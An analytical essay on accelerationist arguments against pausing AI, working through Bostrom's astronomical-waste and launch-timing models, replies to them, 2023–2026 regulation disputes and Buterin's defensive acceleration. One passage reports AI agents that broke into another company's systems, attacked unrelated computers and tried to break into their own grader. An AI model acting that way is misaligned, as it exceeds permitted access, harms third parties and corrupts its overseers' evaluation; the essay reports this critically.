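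The danger depends heavily on who pauses. Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause by a leading developer that uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that nobody's lead is currently more than a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, and if it exempted the military, AI research would move into secret programmes with less oversight. A worldwide ban with effective inspections would reduce that risk, but leave no country free to carry on if the ban lasted too long. Japan closed itself to most foreign trade for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853, but a worldwide ban would leave no outsiders to end it.

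Between these extremes, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training projects for a set time if they were close to building dangerous systems. Inspectors could check that the largest data centres were idle. This would require much less surveillance than searching every home computer, because few organizations can build those centres.

Speed could also lead to tyranny. A company or government that reached superintelligence first might use it to disable its rivals, and an AI-run police force could keep the winner in power without the loyalty of human officers. To show that a slowdown makes permanent tyranny more likely, an accelerationist has to compare the risk under a slowdown with the risk from a race that somebody wins.

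### A worked example

Suppose that going ahead with AI at full speed carries a 10 per cent risk of permanent loss, from every cause together. A pause would cut this risk to 8 per cent, but there is a chance q that the pause never ends and the cosmic future never arrives. Ignoring the tiny delay cost, the pause helps if

0.92 × (1 − q) > 0.90

This is true when q is below 1 − 0.90 / 0.92, or about 2.2 per cent. The table keeps the initial risk at 10 per cent and changes only the risk that remains after the pause.

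| Risk of permanent loss after the pause | The pause helps if its chance of becoming permanent is below |
|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 1.1% |
| 8% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 9.1% |

Accelerationists can oppose a pause without thinking it is likely to last for ever. If the chance of that were more than 10 per cent, the pause would not be worth it even if it removed all the danger. If the pause achieved little, a 1 per cent chance may be enough to make it a mistake.

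The case for speed is strongest when the estimated risk from AI is low and a pause has a real chance of becoming permanent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent and a pause would cut it to 0.08 per cent, the pause helps only if its chance of becoming permanent is below one in 5,000. Few people could be that confident about the politics of ending a pause. In that case, Verdon's two fears, stagnation and central control, matter more than the risk from AI itself.

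However, this calculation depends on the ban being permanent. A ban that lasted 200 years would be terrible for anyone who hoped to benefit from AI, but on Bostrom's 2003 figures it would waste only about 200 billionths of the cosmic future. The German nuclear phase-out shows how a three-month pause can last for over a decade, but it is weak evidence about the chance of one lasting for ever, because a future government could reverse the phase-out.

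A permanent ban on advanced AI might not prevent expansion into space either, since simpler machines or centuries of ordinary growth might be enough. If a civilization that never built AGI had an even chance of reaching a good cosmic future, the condition would be

0.92 × (1 − q) + 0.5 × q > 0.90

and the pause would help as long as q was below about 4.8 per cent. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate q. Its size depends on the pause, so an accelerationist could reasonably oppose an open-ended worldwide ban and accept a one-year suspension with a fixed end date.

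### If machine successors count

A successionist can object that the example counts every AI takeover as a permanent loss. Suppose instead that half of all takeovers would lead to a machine civilization as good as the one humans would have built, and that takeover is the only danger. The initial 10 per cent risk then amounts to a 5 per cent risk of real loss, and the 8 per cent risk after a pause amounts to 4 per cent. This weakens the case for a pause but does not reverse it, since the pause still helps if its chance of becoming permanent is below 1 − 0.95 / 0.96, or about 1 per cent.

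A successionist who doesn't rely on an endless pause needs much more confidence to reverse this conclusion. Let s be the average value of a future after takeover, as a share of the value of a future that humans guide. Cutting the risk of takeover by two percentage points gains 0.02 × (1 − s), while a five-year delay loses about 0.000000005. The pause is therefore better unless s is within about one part in four million of 1. Nobody knows how to compare the two futures that precisely, since nobody knows even whether such an AI would be conscious.

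Someone who thinks machines would make better use of the universe than people, as Faggella thinks a worthy successor would, sets s above 1 and counts a takeover as a gain. But such a person can still prefer to wait for a better successor, because a ten-year delay loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale. And if AI helped a terrorist cause human extinction with a virus, and the AI then stopped for lack of electricity, neither people nor machines would be left to use the universe.

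### The case for speed without the cosmos

Some accelerationists avoid all of this by giving up the cosmic argument. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, rejected longtermist reasoning in January 2026 and argued for acceleration without it. One reason to set the far future aside is that nobody can check a forecast of how a policy will affect the universe a million years from now, while the good that AI might do for people alive today is easier to foresee. An accelerationist who reasons this way can ignore the claim that a tiny reduction in extinction risk outweighs everything else, but can't cite the lost galaxies as a reason for haste, because the far future would be too uncertain to support either haste or a pause.

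Bostrom himself worked out what such an argument implies in a 2026 paper, where he adopts a person-affecting view and considers only people who already exist. About 170,000 of them die every day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are safe.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when

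(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, for instance because it failed to stop ageing, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The case for taking extreme risks therefore depends mostly on the assumption that people would live for centuries.

It also depends on whether people value distant years as much as near ones. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Applying that rate to his simplest model, the limit becomes

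1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03) / (1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 44%

The same person who would have accepted a 97 per cent risk of death should now refuse any risk above 44 per cent, because most of the extra centuries count for almost nothing.

### How long Bostrom would wait

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before superintelligence, 1/40, and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The launch date that maximizes life expectancy is

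t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If t comes out negative, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table gives some of his results, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
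| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it works very fast. The longest waits are best when research progresses at a rate between these extremes. At a 3 per cent discount rate, a 50 per cent risk that never falls changes the answer from "launch now" to "never", so the results are less settled than the model's precision suggests.

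If superintelligence would end all deaths from ordinary causes at once, a five-year pause would allow about 310 million of them. Cutting the risk of human extinction by two percentage points would save, on average, 166 million of today's 8.3 billion people, so a pause that achieved this would have to be shorter than about 2.7 years to save more lives than it lost. By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, the same two points would justify a delay of tens of millions of years. The assumption that deaths would end at once is far too generous to speed, since new medicines take years to test and distribute, but the difference in scale shows why a person-affecting view gives the harm of delay much more weight than the cosmic calculation does.

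Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters at least as much as its length. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, he expects them to make it safer very quickly for a few months, then more slowly. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and about 16 months if it starts at 50 per cent.

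If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan in either case would be what Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would reach AGI at once, pause for 16 months, and then launch 3.7 years earlier than in the default case.

Effective accelerationists would welcome this advice, except for the pause at the end. The advice also depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom assumes but nobody has observed. Without that burst, there would be less reason to hurry. Racing to AGI could also make the pause harder to carry out, because a developer with rivals close behind would have little time for caution before they caught up.

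He adds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours speed. But a treatment for ageing that did not require superintelligence would favour patience, because people could wait for safer AI without dying first. If a therapy expected within five years would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, for example, it might make sense to launch superintelligence 50 years from now. Accelerationists who care most about medicine should therefore consider whether specialized AI could deliver it during a pause on more general systems.

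Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves out future generations and the possibility that AIs matter morally. He also notes that nobody controls the date of superintelligence, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. He concludes that his models imply no particular policy. In the preface to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he says he left an analysis of existential risk for future work, "which might never get done". The original paper called it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version calls it "plausible". "Plausible" fits better because the answer changes with the assumptions.

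### Replies to Bostrom

Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his thinking about AI, objects strongly to the paper. He thinks its stated limits let Bostrom publish a case for haste and then deny recommending it, and that Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis while postponing the one about future generations. The complaint is partly unfair, since Bostrom put "existing people" in his title and had already written several papers about the far future. But more people will hear a slogan such as "swift to harbor" than will learn the assumptions behind it.

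A more serious objection is that people care about more than how long and how well they live. Many want humanity to continue after them, and someone who does would not accept a 95 per cent risk of extinction for a chance at 1,400 years. Bostrom replies to part of this by noting that while grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. But he considers only relatives who already exist, so his reply doesn't address concern for generations not yet born.

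How much most people care about those generations is hard to measure. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that falling birth rates show people put their families' material comfort ahead of having distant descendants. But having few children is weak evidence of indifference to extinction, because someone can choose not to have children and still be horrified at the thought that nobody will ever be born again.

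The same discussion pointed out that if earlier generations had reasoned like this, they would have gambled humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality, and people alive today would probably not exist. Bostrom's defenders can answer that no earlier generation had a plausible route to living for centuries. But if one had, then under his simplest model its members should have accepted nearly any risk, despite the danger to everyone born since.

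Bostrom's simplest model gives an odd result even for people alive today. He notes that x can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A plan certain to kill 90 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140, though hardly anyone would favour it. An equal gamble for everyone is fairer than choosing victims in advance, but both can give the same average.

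A surgeon operates after the patient agrees, but Häggström also points out that Bostrom never discusses whether humanity would agree to the operation. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a permanent ban, so Häggström asks for a solid majority of the world's population. When a commenter raised a similar point on LessWrong, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a choice to inform whoever makes it, without deciding who that should be. He also said that the person-affecting view was not his whole view and might be one part of a more complicated ethics. These replies defend the paper well as philosophy, but they also mean that an accelerationist cannot cite Bostrom as having abandoned his concern about existential risk.

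### Which claims need astronomical waste

The argument from astronomical waste assumes that people who do not yet exist count, that value keeps growing with the number of good lives, and that lives in the far future count as much as lives today. The table sorts the main accelerationist claims by how many of these three assumptions they require.

| Claim | Needs these premises? |
|---|---|
| A short pause is a serious loss because the stars burn unused | All of them |
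| People today owe it to future humans to build a much larger civilization | Some: future people count, and more good lives are better |
| A pause could become lasting stagnation or tyranny | Some, if the main harm is to future generations |
| Machine successors could replace humanity without loss | Some: beings who do not yet exist count, and can make up for the loss of people who do |
| Slowing AI costs the lives of patients and crash victims | None |
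| AI rules give a few companies and governments too much power | None |
| Competition will make AI safe | None |

The claim about unused stars is the hardest to defend. The stars make a short pause a serious loss only if the premises hold, but the premises also make the stars matter so much that even a tiny improvement in the chance of reaching them outweighs the loss from the pause. Only someone who already believed that a pause would not improve that chance could use the stars as a reason for haste.

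Cosmic premises give more support to the claim about stagnation and tyranny. On those premises, a pause that never ends is as bad as any other permanent loss, so even a small chance of one matters. But most people would oppose a worldwide police state because of what it would do to their own children, whether or not anyone ever settles another galaxy.

The claims that need no cosmic premises are also the ones people can investigate. Doctors can estimate how many patients a new treatment would save, and researchers can test whether competing AIs restrain one another. Andreessen already argues mainly this way. Verdon could too, since his warnings about central control would lose little without the Kardashev scale.

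## The cosmic arguments in disputes over pauses and regulation

Between 2023 and 2026, prominent accelerationists rarely mentioned cosmic expansion when they argued over proposals to slow or regulate AI. Verdon was the main exception. Andreessen, his investment firm and the investor David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026, mostly cited economic growth, rivalry with China and the danger of letting a few people control AI. Andreessen also stressed medicine.

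A selection of public statements cannot show how common a reason is across the movement, or what anyone privately believes. Verdon said in 2026 that he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". By his account, Twitter's algorithm rewarded intense agreement and disagreement, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing one, even if his own opinion was more moderate. People also adapt their reasons to their audience, and a lobbyist motivated by cosmic expansion may still talk to a senator about jobs.

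### From the six-month pause to state laws

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published an open letter asking companies for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it, but no leading company announced one.

That June, Andreessen responded to the growing alarm with an essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He promised new medicines, faster growth and fewer deaths in war. He accused some supporters of regulation of wanting protection from competitors, and he called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. He mentioned technologies for reaching the stars only in a list with medicines and solutions to climate change, and his argument did not depend on them. Verdon made the cosmic reason central when he spoke to Fridman in December, though his "hard cutoff" meant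 never building AI, which the letter's signatories had not proposed.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down. Andreessen's firm campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would burden start-ups and discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The governor vetoed it in September. Fortune (2024) quotes Andreessen as writing of "'Regulation' of AI (math)", implying that to regulate AI is to regulate mathematics. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied at a conference that November that the brain is just math too, and that by this reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler. He was right that describing something mathematically does not make it harmless, but neither man's argument involved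 space.

The main dispute of 2025 was over whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. The House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Sacks and Andreessen's firm wanted national rules to override state ones, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would hurt start-ups and hold America back in its race with China. Andreessen had not abandoned effective accelerationism, since Fortune (2025) described him in August as often tweeting "e/acc". But many of the state laws dealt with matters such as faked videos and hiring software, and it would be hard to argue that those laws were delaying expansion into space.

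### What Verdon said in 2026

Verdon was still making the cosmic argument in mid-2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an episode of the Manifold podcast. They spoke in Berkeley at Manifest, a conference where many of the other guests favoured a pause. Verdon told Hsu that climbing the Kardashev scale is "our destiny" and that people must "accelerate or die". He advised a worried young engineer to follow the "Kardashev gradient" of his own life, meaning that he should choose the work that would do most to move civilization up the scale.

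He also described his goal more precisely than before. A civilization's total intelligence, which he called "the ultimate good", is the power it uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt. This partly answers the objection that the Kardashev scale ignores efficiency, but it also makes climbing the scale less important. Verdon hopes that his company's chips will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt. If all the world's computing improved that much, the gain would be as large as if computing used 10,000 times more power, but it would require no new power stations. Increasing civilization's total power use 10,000-fold would raise it by 0.4 on Sagan's formula.

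Verdon's formula still leaves out welfare. He told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, and that pain is a noisy signal of danger to one's survival. Pain's role as a signal may explain why animals evolved to feel it, but a migraine is bad for the person who has it even when it isn't life-threatening.

Hsu asked Verdon what would happen if the people who fear AI won. Verdon described a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, bans everyone else's AI and uses its own to manipulate the public. He said a civilization that kept accelerating would have long lives, a Dyson swarm and settlements on Mars. In his scenario, an asteroid eventually comes, and only the accelerated civilization can deflect it.

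Verdon's asteroid argument is also cosmic, but it concerns survival rather than wasted starlight. Impacts like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years. A five-year pause that left humanity undefended for five more years would therefore add at most a one-in-20-million chance of such an impact. That is ten times the loss that Bostrom's 2003 figures imply for the same delay, but it is still tiny. NASA also changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, without AGI.

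One of Hsu's colleagues then asked Verdon whether he would want China to stop developing frontier AI if the United States did. Verdon didn't say, but argued that even if both countries agreed to pause, they would secretly carry on because there is "too much upside". He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he thinks are only useful for destruction, while intelligence creates order. He called for two rights modelled on the American constitution, one protecting what AI systems write and another letting people own AI computing power. He based this answer on concerns about cheating and central control, and didn't mention the Kardashev scale.

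Verdon told Hsu that he used to want pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is needed. He argued that little information reaches the top of a large society, so the top should make only a few broad choices, as a central bank does when it sets an interest rate. He accepted that some AI regulation might eventually make sense, but thought none of the current proposals had the right scope and preferred no regulation until people understand the technology better. A supporter of pausing could reply that this uncertainty is why developers should slow down.

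### The pacing proposals

Verdon also told Hsu that people who fear AI wrongly imagine it as a selfish human. He said current systems have little or no interest in their own survival. The OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July 2026 partly bear him out. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that some of them sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed. But they also attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, so an AI evidently doesn't need a survival instinct to be dangerous.

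That same month, supporters of a slower approach published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". An article on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, interprets it as making three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that people should prepare a way to slow it down. On 12 September Amodei went further in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported him. Altman added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*

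Several objections to slowing AI did not rely on settling space. Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down, since they were the frontier. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes his reply, in which he said that fear of lawsuits already gave them a reason to make their models reliable. He suspected them of using safety to get regulations that would protect their position, and he doubted that China would join a global agreement. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said a week earlier that AI companies stress security problems because they plan to sell the solutions. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". On the podcast ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, participants discussed how many cancer cures might be lost to an 18-month pause.

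The table sorts the main arguments from the four disputes, along with Verdon's two interviews.

| Who and when | Main reasons | Role of the cosmic reason |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | Medicine, growth, China, companies seeking protection | Mentioned in passing |
| Verdon, 2023 | A larger civilization, fear of central control | Central |
| Andreessen and his firm, 2024 | Start-ups, open models, freedom from control | Absent |
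| Sacks and Andreessen's firm, 2025 | Start-ups, China | Absent |
| Verdon, mid-2026 | Fear of central control, cheating on treaties, destiny | Central, but not in his answer about a pause |
| Sacks, September 2026 | Companies seeking protection, liability, China | Absent |

One possible explanation is that the cosmic story does more to inspire people than to settle policy. Verdon told Hsu that former pessimists write to thank him because his philosophy led them to start companies. He also said he wanted to change public opinion so that governments would not over-regulate AI. The cosmic story can help change public opinion even if no one cites it in a dispute over a bill.

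Another explanation is that many opponents of pacing don't expect AI to change the world that much. Someone who expects AI to be only an excellent tool has no reason to think a year's delay would postpone a Dyson swarm. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that opponents of the July letter want AI to go fast, but that their idea of fast, though extreme by historical standards, is "not all that fast". Mowshowitz supports more caution, so his description of the other side needs checking.

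### Rivalry with China and a cosmic prize

Verdon's claim that the upside is too large for any treaty resembles a result from a mathematical model by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in the New Indian Express article. In the model, two countries decide whether to race for powerful AI or pause, based on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Of these factors, a very large advantage for the winner most reduces the range of cases in which an agreement makes sense. Talk of a cosmic prize could therefore make a treaty harder to reach.

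However, cosmic stakes also make losing control of the AI worse. They give a one-sided reason to race only if someone measures success on a cosmic scale but counts failure as an ordinary accident. The article adds that, in the model, seeing catastrophe as worse stops a trailing country from trying to overtake a leader that has paused, whereas having fewer chips does not. If that is right, evidence about accidents may help an agreement more than export controls would.

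Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's call to slow AI as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also wanted to keep chips from China, and Chinese officials could reasonably see the combination as an attempt to preserve America's lead.

Accelerationists who share Verdon's concern about central power should object to some versions of pacing much more than others. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down while others continued, the gap would shrink. If the leading companies instead got permission to agree on limits for the whole industry, they might keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called them a cartel for this reason.

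Few proposals were clear enough to judge in this way. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained on 18 November that nobody knew what pacing would involve, so opponents attacked measures that supporters did not want. He thought halting AI and resuming later would be a blunder, but still expected governments to try some form of pacing. The underlying dispute was about evidence. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a disagreement over whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research and that each further gain would require more resources. METR, using some private data from Anthropic, guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration. More data could settle that question, which does not depend on the value of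 distant galaxies.

### Musk and the slogan "slow is smooth"

Musk shares Verdon's ambitions in space but not his opposition to slowing AI. Verdon told Hsu that Musk's pitch for SpaceX was "straight up e/acc gospel". But Musk signed the 2023 letter, said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, and wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's post announcing the September essay. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported the endorsement as support for slowing AI.

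Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at between 10 and 20 per cent, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* If he believes that and wants to settle the galaxy, Bostrom's arithmetic strongly favours any pause likely to reduce the risk, so his two positions are consistent. But three words are too little to show that he reasoned this way, and he had other possible motives. Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, and his own AI company would have time to catch up if the leaders slowed down. He founded that company in the year he signed the letter, so his signature is weak evidence of what he would give up.

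Ten days after Amodei's essay, Rao (2026) offered the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. It adapts a saying popular with soldiers, which means that people who hurry lose more time to mistakes than they gain.

The saying can be true of AI if accidents lead to long interruptions. Verdon gave a possible example when he complained to Hsu that a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration had left other customers without access to one of Anthropic's models. But OpenAI paused training of its latest model for only a little over two weeks after its agents misbehaved, then began releasing it. That episode shows that a company can end a voluntary pause quickly, but not what would have happened without the pause.

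### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more detailed alternative in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life enormously better, and he looked forward to humanity heading for the stars. But he thought a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, even on Mars, and that people ruled by a friendly one might be little more than pets.

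Buterin called his approach d/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralization and democracy. People would favour technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, rather than speeding up everything. Examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that engineers can prove free of certain flaws. Verdon told Hsu that better AI is the antidote to harmful AI, which assumes that defence will keep up if everyone's tools improve. Buterin thinks defence may need a head start. He has a good case with viruses, because an attacker needs to release only one, while defenders may have to vaccinate billions of people.

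In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin suggested making people liable for harm done by AI they build or use. Verdon partly agrees, having told Fridman that those who deploy AI should be liable. If liability proved too weak, Buterin wanted a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new electronic signatures every week from several international bodies. Each signature would work for every chip or for none, so officials could not shut down only their critics' computers.

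This design addresses part of Verdon's fear that officials will use safety as cover for favouritism. It conflicts with the right to computing power that he proposed in 2026, though Buterin meant the design for industrial hardware, not home computers. A government might still secretly build chips without the lock, and the international bodies might keep withholding their signatures after the emergency had passed.

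Favouring defence is also harder in AI than in medicine. An AI that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them, so developers would have to control who gets it first. But Buterin's approach gives accelerationists a way to choose between technologies based on what each one does, which the Kardashev scale does not.
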